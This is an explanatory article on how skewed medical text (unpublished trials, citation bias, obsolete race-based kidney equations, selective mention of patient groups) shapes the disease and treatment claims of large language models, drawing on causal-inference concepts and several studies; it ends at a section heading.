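# Medical bias in large language models: how skewed training text shapes claims about diseases and treatments

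## What causal claims, causal graphs and training text are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, some of which concerns health, including research papers, encyclopedias, news stories and forum posts. Patients and doctors ask these models medical questions, and the answers contain claims about who gets a disease, what causes it and what helps. People do not write about diseases, patients and treatments in proportion to how common they are, so a model can learn a distorted picture of medicine even from text that contains few falsehoods. Medical bias in a language model means a systematic gap between the model's medical claims and the best evidence, or an unjustified difference in how its answers treat groups of patients.

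### How a model learns from text

A model's training text, or corpus, is the writing it learns from. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then receives a stretch of text, say "Smoking causes lung", and computes a probability for every token that could follow. Perhaps "cancer" gets 0.85, "disease" gets 0.08 and "damage" gets 0.03 (the figures are invented). The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, without checking whether the sentence is true. This step is repeated trillions of times. Each adjustment is meant to reduce a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.16 if that token was "cancer" and 3.5 if it was "damage".

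The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "lung" has probability 0.4 after "Smoking causes", and "cancer" has probability 0.85 after "Smoking causes lung", then "lung cancer" has probability 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

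Developers call this first stage pretraining and its product a base model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a base model as an approximation of the distribution of language in its corpus, which "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, including those of the half-truths. They also prove that a model trained on a perfectly accurate corpus would still make some errors, because certain facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Skewed text is therefore one of several sources of false medical claims.

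Developers select the text that goes into a training corpus. Most keep their selection secret, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. They sorted the web text into 24 topics and scored its quality within each one. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% and repeat the top 5% seven times. A medical claim on a page in the top 5% would then appear seven times, while the same claim on a discarded page would not appear at all. They also adjusted the mix of topics to improve test results, which raised the share of science and technology far above its natural level. A later stage added 100 billion tokens, including Reddit discussions that another language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

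A base model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model has trained on, describes the common methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on pairs of prompts and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Sometimes an AI model makes the comparisons instead. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces these judgements with a fixed rule, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. In the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* covers, the problems for this last method came from two maths collections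 and a set of checkable instructions, and no rule checked a medical claim.

Post-training can change what a model claims. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that feedback reduces the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but they also argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward confident guessing. Two models can share all their pretraining text and differ only in their post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows one Olmo 3 base model along separate lines of post-training, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one that omits supervised fine-tuning.

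### Association and causation

Two things are associated when knowing about one helps to predict the other. A causal claim is stronger, because it states that changing one thing would change the other. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, explains the difference by which groups are compared. Association compares people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not, while causation compares what would happen to one group if everybody in it received the treatment with what would happen if nobody did.

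In their first example, 13 of twenty patients receive a heart transplant. Seven of the 13 die, compared with 3 of the 7 who do not receive one, so transplants are associated with a higher death rate. The example also stipulates, though nobody could observe this in reality, that 10 of the 20 would have died if all had received a transplant and 10 if none had, so on average the transplant had no effect on deaths. The association could arise if sicker patients were more likely to receive a transplant.

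Mistaking a correlation for a causal effect can be more dangerous when it makes a helpful drug look harmful. Suppose, they write, that aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but people who take it die 1.5 times as often as people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to those at high risk. A doctor who takes the second figure for a causal effect will withhold a drug that saves lives.

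A causal claim can be about risk, so it need not hold for every individual. As *Causality in statistics and data science education* points out, statisticians say that smoking causes lung cancer although not every smoker develops it.

### A causal graph with four variables

A causal graph is a diagram of such claims. Each arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct causal effect, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, since nothing can cause itself. Take smoking, yellowed fingers, lung cancer and breathlessness, with these arrows:

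- smoking → yellowed fingers
- smoking → lung cancer
- smoking → breathlessness
- lung cancer → breathlessness

Four variables allow twelve possible arrows, two for each of the six pairs (Long, Schuster and Piché, 2023, *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*). This graph has four arrows, and the eight missing ones are claims too. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto explain that an arrow means only that one variable *might* affect another, whereas a missing arrow rules out any direct effect. There is no arrow here from yellowed fingers to lung cancer because stained skin does not cause tumours.

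Smoking is a confounder of yellowed fingers and lung cancer, a common cause that makes the two vary together although neither affects the other. Lung cancer is a mediator between smoking and breathlessness because part of smoking's effect on breathing passes through it. The direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness covers every other route, such as damage to the airways. A variable's role depends on the causal question, so if the question is how much breathlessness lung cancer causes, smoking is a confounder because it has arrows into both lung cancer and breathlessness.

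As an invented example of how the graph works, suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 people smoke, half of the smokers have yellowed fingers, and 10% of smokers and 1% of nonsmokers get lung cancer.

| Group | People | Lung cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with yellowed fingers | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Smokers with clean fingers | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Non-smokers, all with clean fingers | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
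| Everyone | 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% |

People with yellowed fingers have a 10% risk, compared with 2% (180 in 9,000) for people with clean fingers. The association is strong, and a doctor could reasonably use it to guess who is in danger. It disappears among smokers alone, because smokers with and without yellowed fingers have the same risk.

Now suppose that someone scrubs every finger clean. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to have. In the graph, as *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, an intervention removes the arrows that lead into the variable and leaves all other mechanisms as they were. Scrubbing removes the arrow from smoking to yellowed fingers. It does nothing to smoking or to lungs, so there are still 280 cancers. Researchers write the difference with a "do":

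Pr(cancer | clean fingers) = 2%, but Pr(cancer | do(clean fingers)) = 2.8%.

The first expression describes people whose fingers are already clean, most of whom do not smoke, while the second describes everyone after the scrubbing. An intervention that stopped everyone from smoking would instead cut lung cancer cases from 280 to 100, or 1% of the 10,000 people. It would also reduce breathlessness, by both routes.

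No trial has randomly assigned people to smoke, because that would be unethical, so the arrow from smoking to lung cancer has to be justified by other evidence. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) recounts the dispute over that evidence. The epidemiologist E. Cuyler Hammond had found that smokers died of lung cancer 9.17 times as often as non-smokers, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.04 to 18.28. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a confounder, a gene that leads people both to smoke and to develop cancer. A reply the next year granted that such a gene might exist, but calculated that it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the whole association. Geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher proposed. But at a given level of smoking, two copies multiply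 the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7, far too little to explain a ninefold difference.

Adjusting for a mediator, a factor through which a cause produces its effect, can also mislead. A study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people put every risk factor into one statistical model, and current smokers came out at lower risk than people who had never smoked. *Lost without a cause* (Van Cauwenberg, De Paepe and Poppe, 2023) offers a causal graph that could explain this result. In the graph, smoking causes chronic respiratory disease, which raises the risk of death from COVID-19. A model that holds respiratory disease fixed therefore leaves out part of the harm that smoking does. It also introduces bias from unmeasured factors, such as air pollution, that affect both respiratory disease and death. The graph is plausible but unproven. The paper also describes how readers interpreted the result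 causally, despite the study's warning against doing so, and how policies followed from that interpretation.

That episode left behind a lot of text. "Smokers had a lower risk of dying from COVID-19" accurately reports a number in a table, but it may well be false as a causal claim. Next-word training doesn't distinguish between the two readings. Long and colleagues add that people online probably use the word "cause" more casually than medical researchers do. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causality for Large Language Models* that models absorb correlations between words instead of causal relations. That seems too strong as a general claim, because text is full of explicit causal statements, many of them based on careful trials, and a model can learn those as readily as anything else. But a model can't intervene on patients during pretraining. It has other people's conclusions,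 in whatever proportions people wrote them down. Researchers can ask a model about each possible arrow in a causal graph, draw the graph that its answers imply, and compare it with a graph drawn from the evidence.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Statisticians call an estimate biased when it differs from the true value in a consistent direction, however much data goes into it. The 2% risk for clean fingers is a biased estimate of what scrubbing would achieve, even though no one was treated unfairly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) applies a version of this idea to language models. It compares the probabilities a model gives to possible continuations of a prompt with those of an ideal predictor, and treats frequent patterns in the training text as shortcuts that can move the model's probabilities away from the ideal ones.

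In law and everyday speech, bias means treating people differently because of their group without good reason. Wu and colleagues, for example, asked Meta's Llama 3 whom "he" refers to in the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended". The sensible answer is the secretary, but Llama 3's answer was the physician, presumably because text often pairs secretaries with "she".

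Medicine also uses "bias" to mean cognitive bias, a habit of thought that leads a doctor to the wrong conclusion, such as clinging to the first diagnosis that came to mind or overdiagnosing flu after a week of flu patients. These biases can enter language models because doctors write up their conclusions, and some of what they write becomes training text.

A true difference between groups is not in itself a bias. Rheumatoid arthritis, for example, is more common in women than in men, so a model that gives both sexes the same risk is wrong. A model that correctly reports the difference could still treat an individual badly, for instance by dismissing a man's swollen joints because most patients are women. Knowing that a disease is more common in one group also doesn't explain why. A gap between two ethnic groups may arise through housing, work or access to care, each of which would be a mediator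 in a causal graph, without any biological difference.

### Patients, text and model

To trace a skewed claim to its origin, researchers need three quantities: how things are among patients, how often the text contains a given statement or pairing, and what the model's output claims. Call them p, t and m. When all three are shares of the same kind, such as the share of women among people with a disease, the model's total error splits in two:

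m − p = (t − p) + (m − t)

Suppose that women make up 70% of actual patients, 55% of the patients in the training text and 60% of those in a model's output. The text understates the share of women by 15 points and the output understates it by 10, so the output is 5 points closer to the true share. Someone who compared the output only with the text would conclude that the model exaggerates the share of women.

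*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared three figures for diseases in demographic groups: the real prevalence, how often terms for the disease and the group appeared within 100 words of each other in online text, and the estimates of GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI. Relative to their real share of cases, women were mentioned too seldom near rheumatoid arthritis and too often near HIV/AIDS. Hispanic people were mentioned near tuberculosis far too seldom relative to both their real share of cases and GPT-4's estimate, so in that instance the model did not simply reproduce the rate at which the words occur together. One likely reason is that a single sentence from a health agency can state the correct figure, but a count of nearby words gives that sentence no special weight. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so the study counted words in other online text as a substitute.

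A model's associations can even be the opposite of those in its training text. ClinicalBERT is an older and much smaller model, trained on hospital notes to fill in missing words. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) took four words that describe a patient's behaviour, such as "refused" and "cooperative", and compared three ethnic groups on each. In 7 of the 12 comparisons, the model's association ran in the opposite direction to the one in its corpus. For example, "refused" was more frequent for Black patients in the notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for them. Twelve comparisons are few, and about six would disagree if the directions were random. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that word counts in the corpus are enough to predict a model's bias.

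Causal claims need more care than shares do, because the three quantities are no longer in the same units. Smoking has an effect of a certain size on patients' risk of lung cancer, but the number of sentences in the text that assert this effect doesn't measure its size. Researchers can compare only whether an arrow is present and which way it points. The arrows for patients still have to be inferred from evidence, which is sometimes as indirect as Hammond's death rates. Where the evidence is thin, a gap between the model and the best available graph may come from an error in the graph.

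## How medical text differs from medical reality

The gap between patients and text, t − p, arises before anyone trains a model. An illness usually appears in a journal because someone studied it, got a result, chose how to describe it and published it. Other writers then repeat some results and ignore others. At each step, some facts are more likely to be passed on than others, and the web pages and news stories in a corpus often draw on journal articles.

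### Patients in trials

Evidence about treatments comes from trial participants, who differ from patients at large. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) covers 329 trials that supported approvals of cancer drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2018 and 2024. For each group, it reports the share of participants divided by the share of new US cases of the same cancer, so a ratio of 1 means proportional enrolment. The ratio was 0.26 for Black patients, 0.50 for Hispanic patients, 0.83 for women and 0.86 for people aged 65 or over. Women's enrolment rose modestly over the period, but enrolment of Black and Hispanic patients did not improve significantly.

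Part of the shortfall is geographical, because many of these trials recruit abroad and the ratio compares all their participants with American cases. Zaaijer and Groen (2025), in *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, found that Black people made up an average of 17.7% of participants in trials held entirely in the United States, which is above their share of the population. Still, only 20 of the 341 trials studied, or 6%, had adequate numbers from each of the country's four largest racial and ethnic groups.

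Lopsided enrolment in a trial may make the resulting claim about a drug false, unless the drug works equally well in everyone. Zaaijer and Groen give the example of a variant of a gene for a drug-processing enzyme that occurs in 76.5% of people with African ancestry and 2.78% of people with European ancestry. A trial with few Black participants could miss the variant's effect. Genetic research is even more lopsided. According to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, as of mid-2025, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease.

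### Missing and altered results

Some trials never appear in a journal. Researchers can count the missing antidepressant trials because a company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 such trials. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials but only 25 of the negative or questionable ones. Ten of those 25 looked positive in print because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. Five more had abstracts that called the treatment effective. Someone who read all the abstracts would find 67 favourable reports out of 77, or 87%, although the FDA considered only about half of the 105 trials positive.

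*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) used almost the same set of trials to measure how much this exaggerates the drugs' benefit and whether the problem has shrunk. It reports effect size as the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations.

| Drugs | Effect size in FDA records | Effect size in journals | Negative trials that journals reported as negative |
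|---|---|---|---|
| 12 older drugs, approved 1987–2002 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 4 of 37 (11%) |
| 4 newer drugs, approved 2008–2013 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The journals' exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from about a third for the older drugs to about a fifth for the newer ones. For the newer drugs, it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those tend to be the doses that did well in trials. The FDA and journal records would both support an arrow from the drug to improvement in a causal graph, but the journals make the effect look larger than it is.

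Reported drug efficacy also varies with who funds the trial. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this difference comes from selective publication, since it shrinks when unpublished trials are included. It is also smaller among preregistered trials.

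Sponsors other than companies also leave trial results unreported. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* covers 347 trials that received ethical approval in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada in 2016. Of these, 20.5% made no results available. Industry-sponsored trials made results available more often than others, in many cases because companies posted them in trial registries. A registry result may be just a table that few people discuss, while a journal article can lead to press releases, news stories and citations.

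### The wording of findings

Researchers who have not run a randomised trial often avoid the word "cause". Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, reviewed 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 prominent journals. To link the supposed cause to the outcome, 45.7% of the abstracts used a form of "associate" and 0.8% used "cause".

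This caution is partly superficial. Reviewers judged that 52% of the abstracts implied causation moderately or strongly, whatever verb they used. About a third recommended some action, and in 44.5% of those the advice required a stronger causal claim than the abstract used to report its finding. For example, a study might find an association between walking and fewer strokes and then advise people to walk more, which makes sense only if walking prevents strokes.

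The ratings are subjective, and two independent reviewers gave the same score only 35.1% of the time. Their disagreement also shows how unclear the vocabulary has become even to specialists. When Haber and colleagues asked 47 reviewers about "associate" on its own, 26 thought it implied at least some causation. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in the randomised trials they checked for comparison, so readers can infer little from it about whether a study could support a causal claim.

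Guidelines then turn findings into advice for doctors. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) sampled 300 statements from four diabetes guidelines and classed 114 as causal. Of these, 31 (27.2%) used stronger causal wording than any study cited to support them.

Some of that strengthening is justified. One guideline states that offering help to quit smoking through diabetes education clinics increased quit rates, while the study behind it reports only that the programme "was associated with" more people quitting. The study was a randomised trial, so the guideline's stronger wording is more accurate. The word "associated" can understate a real effect, as it did here, or make a mere correlation sound causal in another paper. Wang and colleagues could not separate the justified cases of strengthening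 from the unjustified ones.

Plain statements of cause and effect may also be scarcer than one would expect. Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *PubMedCausal*, searched PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers, for the word "causality" and had annotators read 30,000 short passages from the resulting abstracts. Only 13% contained a cause and its effect. The share is probably higher in abstracts generally, because the researchers had discarded every passage containing a number, and results usually include numbers.

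### Repetition

Later authors choose which findings to cite. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* compares citations of eight major trials of tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. Authors cited the trials that showed a significant benefit more than three times as often as the neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as the negative ones. Eight trials are a small sample, and part of the difference may be reasonable, since authors have more occasions to mention a trial that changes practice. Whatever the reason, a citation usually comes with a few words about the result, so a corpus will contain far more sentences in which the drug works than sentences in which it fails.

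Important conditions can also be left out when a finding is repeated. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a one-paragraph letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioids. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 608 articles had cited it by March 2017. More than 70% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Doctors came to prescribe opioids for long-term conditions such as bad backs and severe arthritis, as CBS News pointed out, but the letter had no data on those conditions. The journal added an editor's note to the letter in 2017, but this did not change the articles that had already cited it.

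### The kidney equation

A medical rule can also remain in text long after doctors abandon it. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation published in 1999 also multiplied the result by about 1.2 for Black patients, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159. In the studies behind these equations, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, but the evidence for this was weak. The equations used race in place of whatever caused the difference, as if race were a biological quantity.

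The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated filtration rate falls to 20 millilitres per minute. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before the multiplier would have an estimate of 20.9 after it (18 × 1.159), and would not yet qualify.

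In September 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that does not use race. On average, its estimates are slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for others. But unlike the old equation, it gives two people of the same age and sex the same result for the same blood test, whatever their race.

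By then the multiplier had appeared in textbooks, lecture notes, online calculators and research papers for 22 years. Many of those pages are still online with no note that the rule is obsolete. Articles about the change have to explain the old rule, so they also add passages that mention race and kidney function together. Word counts don't show whether a passage recommends the multiplier or rejects it. Researchers have found that some language models still repeat the old rule.

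### Countries and languages

The studies behind medical advice come disproportionately from a few rich countries. Wang and colleagues traced 191 studies cited to support causal statements in the diabetes guidelines and found that 109 of them (57.1%) came from the United States, which has well under a tenth of the world's people with diabetes. Their sample exaggerates the imbalance because 230 of the 300 statements came from the American Diabetes Association's guideline, but that guideline is a prominent part of the English-language text about diabetes. The findings of a study of diet or access to care in Ohio may not hold in Lagos, and a sentence summarising them may not mention where the study was done.

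Filtering by language narrows the selection further. RedPajama is a public text collection modeled on the training data for Meta's first Llama model. Its sources include the English Wikipedia and C4, a set of web pages filtered to remove text in other languages. That filter would have excluded a Hindi leaflet about tuberculosis, regardless of how many patients it described.

### Selective mention

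Even if journals reported every case, text would still be skewed if authors described some patients more fully than others. Suppose that 30% of the people with a disease belong to group A. Authors state the group for 90% of the patients in A but for only 20% of the rest, perhaps because they think of the rest as the normal case. Out of all cases, the text then contains

- 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 identified as group A
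- 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 identified as some other group

Group A makes up 66% (0.27/0.41) of the cases with a stated group, more than twice its real share, even though no author has written anything false. It makes up only 5% of the other 59% of cases, but readers can't tell because those cases don't state the group.

The same result follows from a short formula for the odds, the ratio of A patients to others:

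odds in the text = real odds × (mention rate for A ÷ mention rate for others)

Here that is 3/7 × 4.5 = 1.93, which again gives 66%. Only the ratio of the two mention rates matters, so if authors stated the group half as often for everybody, the share would stay at 66%. Collecting more text of the same kind would not change it either.

### Race and disease in RedPajama

*Seeds of Stereotypes* looked for this kind of skew in RedPajama, a training dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The researchers searched for 18 diseases, using medical subject headings and extra terms suggested by doctors, then looked for racial and gender terms within 50 words on either side of each mention. Only 8.23% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby, while 43.27% had a gender term. The share with a gender term differed greatly by type of text, at 64.0% in books and 4.5% on arXiv, a site for scientific papers.

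The table shows how the racial terms divided between groups, and the gender terms between women and men.

| Group | Share of terms near diseases | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Women | 43.6% | 50.9% |
| Men | 56.4% | 49.1% |

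Terms for Black people appeared about 1.2 times as often as terms for white people, although white Americans outnumber Black Americans by almost five to one. If selective mention were the whole explanation, the formula above implies that writers would state the race of Black patients nearly six times as often as that of white patients. The researchers offer a similar explanation, suggesting that writers often treat white patients as the default and don't state their race, and that American discussion of race tends to focus on Black and white people to the exclusion of others.

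Selective mention probably doesn't account for all of the difference. "Black" is also a colour, so a keyword search counts a black mole or a black dress mentioned near a disease as a reference to race. "White" has the same problem, as in "white blood cells", so the overall direction of the error is hard to determine. The method also ignores what a sentence means. The researchers give the example of "He discovered ovarian cancer", which counts as a link between men and ovarian cancer.

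The US population is also an imperfect benchmark, because people worldwide write in English and because some of the 18 diseases, such as lupus and sarcoidosis, are more common among Black Americans. So the researchers also compared the text with each group's share of US cases. Mentions of Black people were still too frequent for every disease except hepatitis B. But Black patients were scarce in the cancer trials that Cheng and colleagues studied. A model's training text can therefore contain a great deal that connects Black people with disease, and much less evidence about which treatments work for them.

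The researchers then compared the text with example patients that GPT-4 had written for each disease in an earlier study. GPT-4 exaggerated the share of Black patients even more than the text did, most of all for high blood pressure, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis. Asian patients with hepatitis B were slightly too frequent in the text and far too frequent in GPT-4's cases. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were rare in the text but too common in GPT-4's cases.

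One possible explanation is that a model learns strong associations from the small part of the text that mentions race. Another is that it connects a group with a disease indirectly, through a factor such as poverty, which a count of nearby racial terms would miss. The study could not test either explanation. Several of the same researchers later built Cross-Care, a benchmark that compares such counts with how models rank groups.

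The researchers also argue that no ideal distribution of group terms exists. If text matched the US population, Pacific Islanders would make up 0.2% of racial mentions and could almost vanish from a model's output. Removing all group terms would also remove useful knowledge, such as that lupus is much more common in women. They conclude that the right mix depends on what a model is for and how the text affects its answers. A model asked what share of lupus patients are women should give the real figure, but its training text need not mention women and men in that proportion.

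## How training turns frequent statements into a model's claims

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. In journals, 87% of the published abstracts on antidepressant trials were favourable, although the FDA considered only about half of the trials positive. A model that predicted these abstracts as well as possible would also give favourable results 87% of the time.

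### The best predictor of skewed text

Suppose, to simplify, that each abstract ends with either "the drug was effective" or "the drug was ineffective". After "the drug was", a model gives "effective" the probability p and "ineffective" the probability 1 − p. Averaged over the text, the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is called the cross-entropy:

L(p) = −0.87 ln p − 0.13 ln(1 − p)

L is lowest at p = 0.87, where its slope, −0.87/p + 0.13/(1 − p), equals zero. The average penalty there is 0.39. It would be 0.69 for a model that gave "effective" a probability of 50%, in line with the FDA's records. Training would therefore push the model away from the more accurate figure.

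The same holds for any number of possible next tokens. If q(x) is how often token x follows a given context in the corpus, and p(x) is the model's probability for it, then

L = −Σ q(x) ln p(x) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the next token is, and no change to the model can reduce it. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical.

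This formula does not include the true frequencies among patients. A larger corpus of the same kind helps a model bring p closer to q, but it does not change q. If a group makes up 30% of patients but selective mention raises its share to 66% in the text, the best predictor learns 66%. Developers' choices do change q, because a page they repeat seven times counts seven times.

The formula applies to each context separately, so a model can be more accurate than the example suggests. A large corpus also contains articles about publication bias in antidepressant trials. A model that predicts the corpus well will follow the opening of a typical abstract with optimistic text and a question about publication bias with sceptical text.

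### Why real models depart from the frequencies

No actual model predicts its corpus perfectly. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so a model has to extrapolate from similar ones. It also has a limited number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned.

Models handle facts that appear often in their training text better than rare ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 types of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. The study looked for a single linear formula that would turn a model's internal numbers for any musician into those for the musician's instrument, such as "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". It tested each formula by using it to edit the internal numbers so that the model would name a different instrument. In two models with six to seven billion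 parameters, the edits worked more than 90% of the time once the two terms had appeared together in the training text, on average, between about 1,000 and 2,000 times. A model with one billion parameters needed the terms to appear together about 4,400 times. None of these facts were medical, but many rare diseases probably appear alongside their treatments too rarely to reach these counts.

When a model has seen little about a drug, it can rely on the drug's name. Names ending in "-pril" usually belong to one family of blood pressure drugs, and names ending in "-olol" to another. The Allen Institute for AI's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a test of this shortcut on a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The researchers replaced the ending of a drug's name, the rest of the name or both with invented strings, and measured how the answers changed. For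 12–18% of the drugs, depending on the question format, the answers appeared to follow the ending. For another 51–59%, the model's answer to the real name barely differed from its answer to a made-up one. The rarer a drug was in the training text, the more the answers depended on its ending. Guessing from the ending is often sensible, since drugs in a family share many effects, but it fails when one drug has a side effect that the others lack.

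The wording of a prompt also affects what a model claims. "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" means the same as the sentence with the two names swapped, but Ai2 (2025) reports that language models often prefer one version, and that the preference follows how often the names occur in the training text. Researchers who want to know what a model claims about a disease therefore have to word the question in several ways.

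The software that picks each word can also enlarge a majority. If it always picks the most probable word, a probability of 87% for "effective" becomes 100% of the answers. Developers often use a setting called temperature to make the software favor probable words more or less strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so 87% becomes 98%. This may be one reason why GPT-4's example patients in *Seeds of Stereotypes* overrepresented some groups even more than online text did.

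Post-training on people's preferences trains a model to produce answers that raters like, in addition to matching q. A rater who knows about publication bias may prefer a cautious answer about antidepressants, while another may prefer a fluent and confident one. How much post-training corrects a skew therefore depends on the raters and on whether they saw the claim in question.

### Counting causal statements

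Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the frequency of a causal claim in training text affects a model's answers, in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*. They used OLMo-7B-Instruct and BLOOM-7B1, two older models whose training text anyone can search. For each claim, they searched for about twenty phrasings, such as "A causes B", "A leads to B" and "B is a result of A". In an example from the preprint, "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times, compared with 99 for "lung cancer causes smoking".

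They then took 1,900 causal relations from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and 814 from CauseNet, a database of causal claims extracted from the web. For each relation, they asked the models both "Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?" Each model answered every question ten times, and they used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence. The models were more accurate on relations that their training text stated more often. Their confidence in a correct relation tended to fall as the reverse relation became more common relative to it in that text.

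However, frequent relations might be easier for other reasons. People often write that smoking causes cancer because the evidence is overwhelming. To separate frequency from plausibility, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations and trained OLMo further on text that stated them 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. In another experiment, they stated every invented relation 1,000 times and added up to 1,000 statements of its reverse ("B causes A") or its negation ("A does not cause B"). Both additions reduced the model's confidence in the original claim.

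Because the relations were invented, the experiment is good evidence that repetition alone can lead a model to make a causal claim. It also shows that explicit denials make the model less likely to make a claim, an effect that counting nearby words would miss. Articles that reject the old race multiplier for kidney function may therefore do some good in a training corpus. But additional training on a small set of artificial sentences differs from pretraining on trillions of tokens, where each claim appears among many related ones.

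The reported correlations are also less precise than they look. Feng and colleagues sorted the real relations into a few frequency bands and correlated the band averages, which hides the variation between individual relations. For OLMo on ConceptNet, the correlation between confidence and the relative frequency of reversed statements was −0.98 by the usual measure but only −0.4 when calculated from ranks. One or two extreme bands probably account for much of the difference. Each experiment with invented relations had four levels of repetition. The rank correlation for reversed statements was −0.8, and four levels in random order would give a correlation at least that negative one time in six.

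A "yes" from a small model may also be very weak evidence of what it has learned. When the prompt contained no worked examples, OLMo agreed with 97% of CauseNet's correct statements, but its scores imply that it also agreed with about 80% of the reversed ones. With three worked examples, the figures were 88% and 46%. GPT-4o, a later and larger model from OpenAI, agreed with 96% of the correct statements and 16% of the reversed ones. If a model is asked only whether smoking causes lung cancer, and not whether lung cancer causes smoking, a tendency to agree can be mistaken for knowledge.

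CauseNet has another weakness as a test of bias. Feng and colleagues selected relations that at least 100 web sources supported and treated them as correct. This works well enough for smoking, but a model that repeated a widespread medical error would also be marked correct.

The models' answers did change with the circumstances described. For 100 CauseNet relations, Feng and colleagues added short scenarios that made the cause more or less likely to have its effect, such as a city with poor drainage for rain causing flooding. OLMo answered "yes" 89% of the time with no scenario, 99% when the scenario made the effect more likely and 62% when it made the effect less likely. A model's causal claim therefore depends on the prompt, and details about a patient may change it for good or bad reasons.

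### Diseases and ethnic groups in Cross-Care

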